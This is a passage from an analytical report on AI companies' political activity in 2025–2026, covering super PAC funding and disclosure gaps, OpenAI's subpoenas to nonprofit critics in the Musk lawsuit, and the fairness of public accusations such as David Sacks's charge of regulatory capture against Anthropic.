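According to Citation Needed, those three committees raised $12.9 million and spent $23.3 million. The tracker's fundraising total probably leaves out transfers within the network. If so, about $10 million came from the nonprofit, Public First Action, and voters could not trace that money any further.

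Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that none of it go toward influencing candidates' elections. This restricts the group's overall election spending much less than it restricts the use of Anthropic's money, because $20 million for policy work frees other donors' money for campaigns. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, treats the gift as money flowing through to the election committees. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group met the condition, since it does not have to publish which donor's money paid for what. Anthropic could ask the group to publish an audited account of how it spent the gift.

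Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC in the network, so FEC records name him. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported the donation in July, well before the November vote, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. A few Anthropic employees had also given Defending Our Values between $1,000 and $100,000 each. These personal gifts are easier to trace than most of the money behind the nonprofit.

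Both sides have a reason to hide their donors. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC. Guardrails Alliance, a committee that opposes Leading the Future, paid for the poll, and people often misjudge how a fact would change their vote, but a candidate's consultant would still take the result seriously.

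### Meta's committees and Musk's checks

Meta funds its political committees as a company, so the public can tell whose politics they serve. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into META California, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. It also has a committee for Texas races, Forge the Future, and one for Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow. Particle News reported $45 million for the American Technology Excellence Project and another $65 million for partisan committees, but $65 million is the sum of Meta's two largest gifts, so the report probably counted some money twice.

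A voter in Texas or Illinois could not connect those committees to Meta by their names and would have to search state records. As of late June, the two largest committees had become inactive and Meta's network had spent only $1.9 million. Unspent money can still have an effect, since a legislator who knows that $45 million is available may be influenced before any advertisement runs.

Elon Musk gave $486 million to candidates and committees in the 2026 elections, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026). The filings name him, but $41 million of the money came in the final days of the campaign and was not disclosed until committees filed reports in December. Andreessen and Horowitz also made late gifts of $2.5 million each to President Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Voters could not consider these late gifts before they voted.

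### What better disclosure laws would fix

In a case study, Campaign Legal Center argues that the AI industry is copying the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily on elections to hold off regulation, and that the resulting money drowns out everyone else. The group recommends stronger transparency rules, stricter enforcement of the independence of super PACs, and an end to unlimited election spending by corporations and billionaires.

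The transparency rules would do the most to close the gaps described above. A law requiring nonprofits to name the original source of political money would expose the donors behind Build American AI and Public First Action, and a working FEC could rule on the Delaware companies. The center's third recommendation would probably require a constitutional amendment or a reversal by the Supreme Court.

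The center's total of more than $180 million counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. Anthropic's gifts are on record, but OpenAI says it has never given to a super PAC, and nothing in Leading the Future's filings contradicts that. Adding a company's gifts to its executives' gifts makes it unclear whether the money represents the company's politics or the executives'.

### When is a personal gift the company's politics?

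On June 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded PAC. It said that the Brockmans supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI did not direct the group or have "visibility into their operations". It added that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

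The statement came shortly after the tense May meeting where staff confronted Lehane, and it pleased some of them. According to Transformer, Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said staff could now show it to congressional offices. Ten days later, Brockman sent his Slack message about giving no more money. Guardrails Alliance claimed that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind, which fits the timing and Brockman's remark about distraction.

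The statement omitted that OpenAI had funded a California committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The claim to have given nothing to "campaigns" is true only if the word means candidates' campaigns. A company that asks the public to judge it by what it says openly should have mentioned the committee.

The other omission was Lehane's role. Transformer reported that he was among those who advised on creating Leading the Future, its super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles also believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the two operatives who run the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI said Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up" and has no current involvement. Lehane told Wired he had advised Brockman only in a very general way.

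OpenAI's statement says that employees who advise political organizations speak for themselves. That is reasonable for an engineer who volunteers at weekends, but Lehane's job is to handle OpenAI's politics, and his advice on starting a political group is hard to separate from that job. An OpenAI spokesperson had also said that the company gave the network no "funding or any support", but Lehane's advice was support from the company unless he was acting purely as a private citizen.

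Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, went further in a May 3 text message to Transformer, saying that "four separate entities" funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say" but deal directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat. Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffat and Vlasto alone made the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

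Leamer was in a position to know who paid him. But he may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, whose employer is listed as OpenAI in the FEC report, and no known document shows a payment from the company. So his remark is weak evidence that OpenAI paid, and somewhat better evidence that people inside the network thought of Brockman's money as OpenAI's. The denial about the Brockmans is also narrower than it sounds, because they had given half the money Leading the Future had raised by the time it sent $500,000 to Build American AI.

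Four criteria can make the judgment less arbitrary:

- **Source of funds.** If the company paid, or reimbursed the donor, the gift is the company's.
- **Advice.** If staff whose job is politics helped to plan the recipient's work, the company shares responsibility for what they helped to plan.
- **Shared staff.** If the same people work for both the company and the recipient, or the company chose the recipient's leaders, the separation is doubtful.
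- **Aligned aims.** If the recipient wants what the company wants, that supports the other evidence but proves little alone, because people often share their employer's views.

Donations by OpenAI employees to the opposition show that a committee's aims and a donor's employer are not enough to attribute a donation to a company. Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, including $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, according to Fearn. The FEC's records connect these donors to OpenAI just as they connect Brockman. Guardrails' support for tighter rules is arguably closer to OpenAI's 2026 policy agenda than Leading the Future's program is, but nobody thinks OpenAI is paying to defeat its own president's committee.

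| Criterion | Brockman to Leading the Future | Amodei to Public First | Musk to Republican committees | OpenAI staff to Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of funds | Personal | Personal, but Anthropic also funds the parent nonprofit | Personal | Personal |
| Advice from the company | Yes, when the group was forming | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Shared staff or chosen leaders | Lehane reportedly chose a co-leader | None reported | None reported | None reported |
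| Aligned aims | Close in 2025, partly diverged in 2026 | Close | Loose; mostly general Republican causes | Close to OpenAI's 2026 agenda |

By these criteria, Brockman's $25 million was not OpenAI's money, but OpenAI's political chief helped create Leading the Future, so the company shares responsibility for its creation. There is little evidence that OpenAI has steered the group since then. Transformer noted that Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act, after OpenAI's position had shifted. But Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that Build American AI criticized the audit requirement in SB 315, which OpenAI had accepted. As of October, the super PAC was still backing candidates who favored preemption.

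Amodei's gift matters less in judging Anthropic, because the company had already given far more to the same network in its own name. The public learns little about Anthropic's politics from his $1 million that it could not learn from the company's $40 million.

Musk is the hardest case. There is no sign that xAI paid, but because he controls the company, the formal separation between them means less. Most of his money went to ordinary Republican campaigns, so it is better evidence of his party preference than of his views on AI policy.

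Bruce Freed, who leads the Center for Political Accountability, says boards should consider the reputational risk when executives' personal giving overlaps with the company's regulatory interests. A board could ask executives to report such gifts but have no power to veto them, which would respect the executives' political rights. It could also publish what help company staff gave the recipient, and when. If OpenAI had done this in August 2025, most of the dispute about Lehane would not have happened.

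### Anonymous accounts and paid influencers

OpenAI's June 1 statement also set a rule for advocacy groups in the AI debate. They should say openly which policies they want and on whose behalf they speak, and they should avoid "tactics like astroturfing". Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts on X, after the Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticizes AI companies, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed them.

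The accounts broke the rule, since anonymous accounts run by a paid contractor are clearly astroturfing. Blaming a vendor is at most a partial excuse. Build American AI's managers may not have approved the accounts, but a group that pays for advocacy is responsible for checking how its contractors carry it out. Vendors' names also matter because, when a committee pays a company that hides its subcontractors, outsiders cannot trace accounts like these to whoever ran them.

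Lorenz had earlier uncovered a campaign that paid influencers to spread anti-China messages. According to Transformer, the agency that ran it told her it reported directly to Vlasto, which would tie the campaign much more closely to the network's leadership than the anonymous accounts are. Paying influencers is not astroturfing if they tell their followers who is paying. If these influencers did not, the campaign broke OpenAI's rule too, because viewers would mistake an advertisement for a personal opinion.

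OpenAI ran neither operation, so neither is a breach by OpenAI itself. But under the rule, OpenAI should name the network, which its president funded and its political chief helped to start, and apply the rule to it. Lehane came close when he told a reporter that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics", but he said this before the statement and the admission about the accounts.

### Scores on the disclosure checklist

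The scores below apply the disclosure test's four questions to the companies' conduct in 2025 and 2026. "Yes" means the company made the information public itself. "Partly" means it published some of the information, or the public has to piece it together from other people's filings and the press. "Unclear" means the public evidence about these campaigns is not enough to answer the question, and it is not a finding of secrecy. The scores exclude executives' personal gifts. For Alphabet and Meta, both listed companies, the CPA-Zicklin Index covers general policies on election spending more fully.

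| Developer | Publishes direct political spending? | Publishes payments to intermediaries? | States positions on particular bills? | In time for the public to use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partly: its June statement omitted the California committee | Partly: denies paying Leading the Future; trade association payments unclear | Yes since June 2026; evasive about SB 53 in 2025 | Partly: the California committee named its sponsor, but Lehane's role came out through the press |
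| Anthropic | Partly: its PAC reports to the FEC | Partly: announced its gifts to Public First Action; trade association payments unclear | Yes: published its letters on SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 | Yes for its own gifts; no for how the nonprofit used them |
| Google | Partly: its PAC and state gifts appear in filings | Unclear | Partly: open on preemption, not on the RAISE Act | Unclear |
| Meta | Partly: the press uncovered its $5 million ballroom gift | Partly: filings show its gifts to its own committees | Partly: open on SB 1047, not on the RAISE Act | Partly: committee names in Texas and Illinois hide the sponsor |
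| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Partly: backed SB 1047 | Unclear |

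## What do OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics show?

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits in 2025 while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk. The company wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was behind their criticism. That was a fair question for one or two of the groups, but OpenAI demanded much more information than the question required. Nobody has proved that OpenAI meant to frighten the groups, but the demands were a heavy burden on small organizations whatever its intent.

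### The lawsuit and the subpoenas

Musk co-founded OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, and invested $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2024 he sued, accusing Sam Altman and Altman's top deputy of shifting OpenAI to moneymaking without Musk's knowledge. OpenAI was planning to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI.

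OpenAI (2025) countersued Musk in April, accusing him of a "relentless" campaign of press attacks, malicious posts, harassing legal claims and a "sham bid". The counterclaims matter because a lawyer may subpoena an outsider only for material that bears on a claim or defense in the case. Secret payments to OpenAI's critics could have been part of such a campaign, although OpenAI did not mention any in its summary of it.

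The subpoenas began in August 2025. The table shows what each group had done and what OpenAI wanted from it.

| Group | What it had done | What OpenAI asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Filed a brief in Musk's case; helped to draft California's SB 53 | Ties to Musk and Meta, all funders, everything on SB 53 and on OpenAI's structure |
| The Midas Project | Published *The OpenAI Files*, a critical 50-page report; organized an open letter | All funders, everything on OpenAI's governance and possible investors |
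| San Francisco Foundation | Petitioned California's attorney general about the restructuring | Ties to Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta; everything on OpenAI's structure |
| Ekō | Campaigned to keep OpenAI a nonprofit | All funders, everything on OpenAI's governance |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Joined a campaign against the restructuring | Everything on SB 1047 and on AB 501, a bill that might have blocked the restructuring |
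| Future of Life Institute | Campaigned against large-scale risks from AI | Requests that its co-founder Anthony Aguirre called "quite broad" |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Criticized OpenAI | Details not reported |

OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025). A sheriff's deputy came to the door with a subpoena while Calvin was having dinner. On August 19, a man from Smoking Gun Investigations brought legal documents to the Oklahoma home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* (Field, 2025). Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, received a personal subpoena in August, and the institute received one on October 2.

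The public learned about the requests in stages. In September, the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was looking for ties to Musk and Zuckerberg, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits* repeated that account. Calvin did not reveal the request about SB 53 until October 10, after Governor Newsom had signed the bill. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that he had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits. On October 15, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven groups.

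### OpenAI's defense

*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints two statements on X in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. His best argument concerned Encode, which had filed an amicus brief (a submission from an outsider seeking to advise the court) in support of some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and that it was odd for a safety group to side with Musk, who owns a competing AI company. He wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI".

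OpenAI had some reason to suspect Musk of recruiting allies. He had approached Zuckerberg about financing the takeover, according to court filings described in Fortune (2026), though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta joined the bid. In August 2025 the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that Musk had to face OpenAI's claims about his campaign against it (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI could therefore have used evidence that Musk was secretly helping its critics to support those claims.

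Kwon also defended how OpenAI had delivered the subpoenas, saying that its law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers, and that someone had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Persistent personal service was normal in this case. Musk's side tried 11 times to serve a former interim chief executive of OpenAI before a judge allowed it to use Federal Express, according to Eslinger (2025), in *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'*. So the deputy's visit to Calvin, however alarming, is weak evidence of intimidation.

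Kwon explained the breadth of the requests by saying that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. A group with nothing relevant could say so. The litigator Ray Seilie made a good point in OpenAI's favor. The company could have made Calvin answer questions under oath for a full day, but it asked only for documents, which suggested to Seilie that it was sincerely looking for a link to Musk.

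### What the recipients objected to

Kwon published OpenAI's nine requests to Encode so that people could judge them. Five are limited to dealings with Musk, his associates, Meta or the Future of Life Institute, and one concerns attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three have no such limit and cover the identity of every funder, with dates and amounts; all documents about OpenAI's governance or any change to it; and all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

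The wording undermines Kwon's claim that the real target was Musk. The request about SB 53 mentions Musk only as an example of what it includes. The next request, about an open letter to OpenAI, covers only his involvement in the letter, so OpenAI's lawyers knew how to limit a request to him. Another request already covered any coordination with him in Encode's lobbying about OpenAI, so the SB 53 request mostly added documents that had nothing to do with him. Kwon also said that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53", which makes it hard to believe that the bill was incidental.

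If Encode had complied, it would have handed over Calvin's messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about a bill that protects whistleblowers. Johnston said the requests to the Midas Project amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had spoken to about the restructuring. His reading of their effect was reasonable, because a demand for every document about a subject includes emails to reporters. *The OpenAI Files* also drew on confidential conversations with former staff.

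Johnston said that OpenAI had never asked him whether Musk funded his group and that he would gladly have told it no. He pointed out to Field that the Midas Project's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year. Judith Bell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief impact officer, said that the foundation had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

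The subpoenas were a considerable burden for groups this small. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin estimated that volunteer lawyers saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said that every insurer he approached after the subpoena refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one gave the dispute between OpenAI and Musk as the reason. OpenAI probably did not foresee the insurers' refusals, but the legal bills were easy to foresee. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay them.

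### What the subpoenas produced

OpenAI obtained little from the subpoenas. Encode objected in writing and handed over nothing, and Calvin told Goldman that he had heard no more from the company. Kwon similarly said that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered, and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Johnston also did not produce everything OpenAI had asked for.

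No court is known to have ruled on any of the nonprofits' subpoenas. A recipient can object in writing, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. OpenAI does not appear to have done so, and it is not known to have formally withdrawn any of the subpoenas.

Calvin and thezvi both cite a magistrate judge's criticism of OpenAI, which concerned its requests for evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire it. The judge had allowed OpenAI to seek this evidence, then reconsidered after seeing how much it was asking for. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 the judge blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's role for the time being. OpenAI had insisted that its requests were targeted and covered "weeks, not years". The ruling is good evidence that OpenAI's lawyers were overreaching elsewhere in the case that month,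 but it did not decide anything about the nonprofits.

No public evidence has emerged that Musk paid for any of the groups' campaigns against the restructuring, which OpenAI completed in October 2025. On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. The jury did not decide whether his accusations were true, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI won on a question about what Musk had known and when, which the nonprofits' donor lists could not have helped to answer. OpenAI's lawyers could not have counted on that outcome in August 2025.

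### A test of proportionality

The restraint test, which turns on whether a tactic works through cost or fear, is harder to apply to subpoenas than to attack advertisements. Subpoenas always impose some cost, and courts could not work without them. Five questions help to separate a reasonable demand from an excessive one:

1. Litigation need: how much does the material matter to a claim or defense the court is about to decide?
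2. Scope: does the demand stop where the need stops?
3. Less intrusive means: could the company have asked politely, or obtained the material from its opponent?
4. Timing: does the litigation explain why the demand arrived when it did?
5. Foreseeable effect on speech: would a sensible person expect the demand to discourage lawful criticism?

US courts ask similar questions. Federal rules require demands for evidence to be proportional to the needs of the case. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the First Amendment gives some protection to a political campaign's private communications. A strong need for evidence can justify a heavy burden, but a company cannot justify any burden to get material it does not need, so demands usually fail because they are too broad.

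### Encode, which had entered the case

OpenAI had a modest need for information from Encode. Encode's brief gave OpenAI a better reason to ask who was behind it than a press release would have, but filing it did not make Encode a party to the case. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, called it highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing such a brief, and noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. Page is not neutral, because he has worked with several of the subpoenaed groups. He also said the brief disclosed its funding. Kwon could still be right that Encode had not named every donor, but Encode had no duty to do so.

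OpenAI's need was also less urgent than Kwon implied. Gonzalez Rogers had postponed the company's harassment claims until after the first phase of the trial, according to *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk*, a news report from August 2025. OpenAI had also lost some of its defenses that summer, according to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*. This narrowed the case further.

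The scope is much harder to defend. Questions about Musk's role in founding Encode, his gifts to it and any coordination between them are relevant to the case, but the three unlimited requests are not. The request about SB 53 is the worst because it would have given OpenAI an opponent's private lobbying records on a bill that would regulate the company.

Musk was the obvious source for evidence of his own payments. OpenAI had some reason to distrust what he supplied, since his side had said it lacked documents about the bid because most of the discussions were oral. But that was a reason to question Musk and his fellow bidders under oath, which OpenAI also asked to do. Meta, which OpenAI had also subpoenaed, objected on similar grounds, telling the court that any relevant communications "should be sought from those entities" that joined the bid, according to Fortune (2025).

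OpenAI's lawyers may have had to send the August subpoena that summer because of the court's schedule, since Kwon said on October 10 that the evidence period was over. But the timing also has a troubling possible explanation, because Encode was then campaigning for SB 53 and OpenAI asked Newsom that same month to exempt it from the bill. The court's schedule cannot explain why OpenAI used the subpoena to request information about the bill.

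OpenAI could have justified a letter to Encode, and probably a subpoena limited to Musk, Meta and the funding of the brief. The subpoena it sent fails the test because it was too broad and would predictably affect people who had confided in Encode. Calvin partly accepted this distinction, writing that if OpenAI had only asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith".

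### The groups that stayed out of the case

According to Page, the Midas Project, Ekō and LASST had not filed briefs. Kwon said OpenAI subpoenaed such groups because they had run campaigns backing Musk's "opposition to OpenAI's restructure", some of them soon after forming, and gave the Midas Project as an example. Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old. That puts its founding in about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, a state case that he later dropped. The timing did coincide, but many people opposed the restructuring for reasons unrelated to Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, described skepticism about it as the majority position among people who work on AI safety.

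Several of the groups were unlikely to be secret allies of Musk. Johnston had said that Musk ran xAI so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison". Ekō had campaigned against Musk's role in the federal government, and it told OpenAI before the subpoena arrived that more than 70% of its money came from small donations. OpenAI already had direct denials from Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation. A company does not have to accept a denial, but it should have some evidence against the denial before demanding a critic's files.

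The Future of Life Institute is the exception because Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so a question about more recent gifts was reasonable. OpenAI also had some reason to send requests to LASST, since Musk publicly supported SB 1047 and shared AB 501's aim of stopping the restructuring. But neither connection justified demanding every document LASST held on the two bills, one of which, SB 1047, Newsom had vetoed the year before.

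These subpoenas fail the test more clearly than Encode's. OpenAI had little reason to think the groups held useful evidence. It still asked for the names of all their funders and all their documents on the restructuring, while the attorneys general were deciding whether to allow it. Bell called the request to the San Francisco Foundation "clearly a fishing expedition". Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to bury his group in paperwork during those weeks. He had no proof of that motive, but the burden would have been the same if OpenAI had made an honest mistake.

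Reversing the roles gives the same answer. If Musk had used the lawsuit to demand the donor lists and private emails of every charity that praised the restructuring, OpenAI would have had good reason to call it harassment. OpenAI had accused him in its counterclaims of making a "pretextual demand for corporate records".

Asking critics who funds them is still legitimate, and a nonprofit that presses others to disclose their donors should expect the same question. OpenAI could have asked publicly and let people draw conclusions from any refusal to answer.

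### Intimidation or careless lawyers?

The journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving like this. He also thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That explanation fits the evidence at least as well as a plan to frighten critics, especially since OpenAI did not pursue Encode after it refused. But Kwon called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation" instead of blaming the lawyers, and that made the company responsible for the requests even if no executive had read them beforehand.

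The strongest criticism from inside the company came from Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. He wrote on X that he was possibly risking his career by saying "this doesn’t seem great". Achiam agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI and had extensive reach, but said the company could fight him using what was already public. He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He set aside his own views on SB 53, so his objection did not depend on support for the bill.

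Achiam's criticism shows that an employee who shared OpenAI's view of Musk could still find its conduct excessive. It isn't evidence of a plan to intimidate, because he did not claim inside knowledge of why OpenAI sent the subpoenas. Steven Adler, a former employee, guessed that almost nobody at the company knew about them. If he was right, most staff could not have objected in time, and OpenAI lost a possible check on its conduct.

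Achiam compared the episode with OpenAI's agreements barring departing employees from criticizing it, which became public in 2024. He said the company had recognized and corrected that mistake. This time Kwon answered the criticism by defending the subpoenas again and publishing the one to Johnston. After the evidence period closed, OpenAI could still have apologized for the requests about legislation, a correction of the kind the Erb Principles call for.

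The subpoenas' effects outlasted the lawsuit's evidence period. In January 2026, Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* described an interview in which Johnston said it was "a bit scary" that such a valuable company had his address. OpenAI now has a large charitable foundation, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among the reasons other nonprofit leaders are uneasy about it.

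## When is a public accusation against a critic or rival fair?

OpenAI could have publicly asked its critics who paid them instead of subpoenaing them. A public accusation creates no legal bills, and a company has as much right as anyone to make one. It can still be unfair, because a claim that nobody can check may ruin a critic's reputation and leave the critic's argument unanswered. AI companies, their allies and their opponents have made many accusations against one another since 2025. Most began with something true about a person's money or career, but the accuser concluded far more than that fact supported.

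### A test from the good-faith clause

Under the Erb Principles, which Lyon and Doty reproduce in full, companies should contribute to public debate "in good faith, based on evidence". An outsider can seldom tell whether an accuser is sincere, but can examine the accusation:

1. Is it specific enough that it could turn out to be false?
2. Has the accuser offered evidence that an outsider can check?
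3. Does it bear on the policy, or on how far to trust the speaker about the policy?
4. Can the target reply, and would a good reply settle anything?
5. Has the accuser also answered the target's argument, or only discredited the person making it?

The most important question is whether the company addresses the critic's argument, because an attack on someone's character works just as well when that person is right. A company may still make a true and relevant claim about a critic if it also addresses the argument.

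A Bloomberg Law article applies the clause to campaigns against green electrification and treats "disinformation at odds with accepted science" as a plain breach. Evidence about motives is harder to find, because no body of research can settle why a company supports a bill. An accuser has to rely on filings, dates and conduct. The Principles cover only companies, but several of the accusers here were officials, candidates or campaigners. The questions apply to all of them, because it would make little sense to judge one side of an argument and excuse the other.

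### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", 404 Media reported. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

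Sacks's charge was relevant, since legislators should discount Anthropic's warnings if they are a pretext for holding back competitors. Its most specific part, that Anthropic was mainly to blame for the state laws, was weak. Anthropic was the only major developer to back California's SB 53, but it endorsed the bill only days before the legislature passed it. According to Pigman, legislators in dozens of states have introduced hundreds of AI proposals, which is far too many for one company to be the main cause. The claim that the warnings are a strategy is nearly impossible to disprove, because anyone who believes it can count each new warning as further proof. Sacks also did not answer Clark's argument that AI systems are hard to predict.

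Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, writing that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

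The exemption is the best evidence against Sacks's charge, because it spares the companies he said SB 53 was damaging from the law's main duties. But Amodei did not address a more plausible version of the charge, that SB 53 helps Anthropic by holding its large rivals to practices Anthropic already followed.

Amodei spent much of the statement on other matters, praising Vice President JD Vance, mentioning a $200 million defense agreement and pointing out that Anthropic had hired Republicans. He did not name Sacks or question his motives, which was restrained and also prudent, since Sacks worked for a government that was one of Anthropic's customers. Sacks denied targeting the company and noted that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

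Among developers, Elon Musk joined in most openly. He runs xAI, a direct competitor, and endorsed Sacks in one word, without adding evidence. On the other side, the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and properly disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had a stake in it. He then complained that "some other labs" had released "bots that sometimes go full-fascist", without naming a lab that could reply. Sacks answered by calling Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", which had nothing to do with AI.

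Nolan reported no reaction from OpenAI, Google or Meta, though Hoffman had praised OpenAI and Google in the same post. The companies may have commented elsewhere. Even if they didn't, their silence would prove little, because a company has no duty to defend a competitor and may have good reason to avoid a quarrel with the White House.

The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei boasted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "Complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker's claim was specific, but he named no witness, so outsiders can only choose whom to believe. Sacks correctly noted that Amodei himself had not addressed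 the claim, but a personal denial would not have settled the matter either.

Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture, but he also made an argument about policy. He said that a federal agency for AI, which he compared to the offices that license drivers, would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". The strength of that objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he conceded that big chains find compliance easier. Amodei also conceded that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. Readers could learn more about regulation from this exchange than from anything Sacks had written about Anthropic's motives.

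### Who pays the critics?

In November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its $1 billion. He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups that warn about extreme risks from AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traced much of the groups' money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The largest source was Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy.

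Weiss-Blatt's work on the funding is legitimate. She named donors and an amount, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, speaking to Roytburg, defended the grants instead of denying them.

Sacks's conclusion does not follow. The $1 billion paid for studying the risk as well as warning people about it, and Open Philanthropy's share includes technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the publicity budget was smaller than $1 billion. As evidence that the money had changed opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the gap to be evidence of the donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in support of the donors' movement, effective altruism, made the better point that most people worry about cheating, bias and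 job loss, whereas the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors had manufactured the public's fears, the two sets of concerns should be more alike.

Asking who funds a group is fair, since the disclosure test requires the same openness from companies. The answer is most useful when an audience has to take the speaker's word, such as when a group claims to represent ordinary parents or describes research it has not released. It matters much less when the whole argument is public. If a nonprofit argues that a 72-hour reporting deadline would help officials contain an accident, legislators can examine the claim without knowing who funded the nonprofit. As Adelstein put it, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

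An accuser who only asks about a critic's funding, or who treats a gift as proof that the donor is in control, avoids the critic's argument. Kwon's suspicion that Musk was behind OpenAI's critics may have been useful in a lawsuit, but it could not show that the critics were wrong about SB 53.

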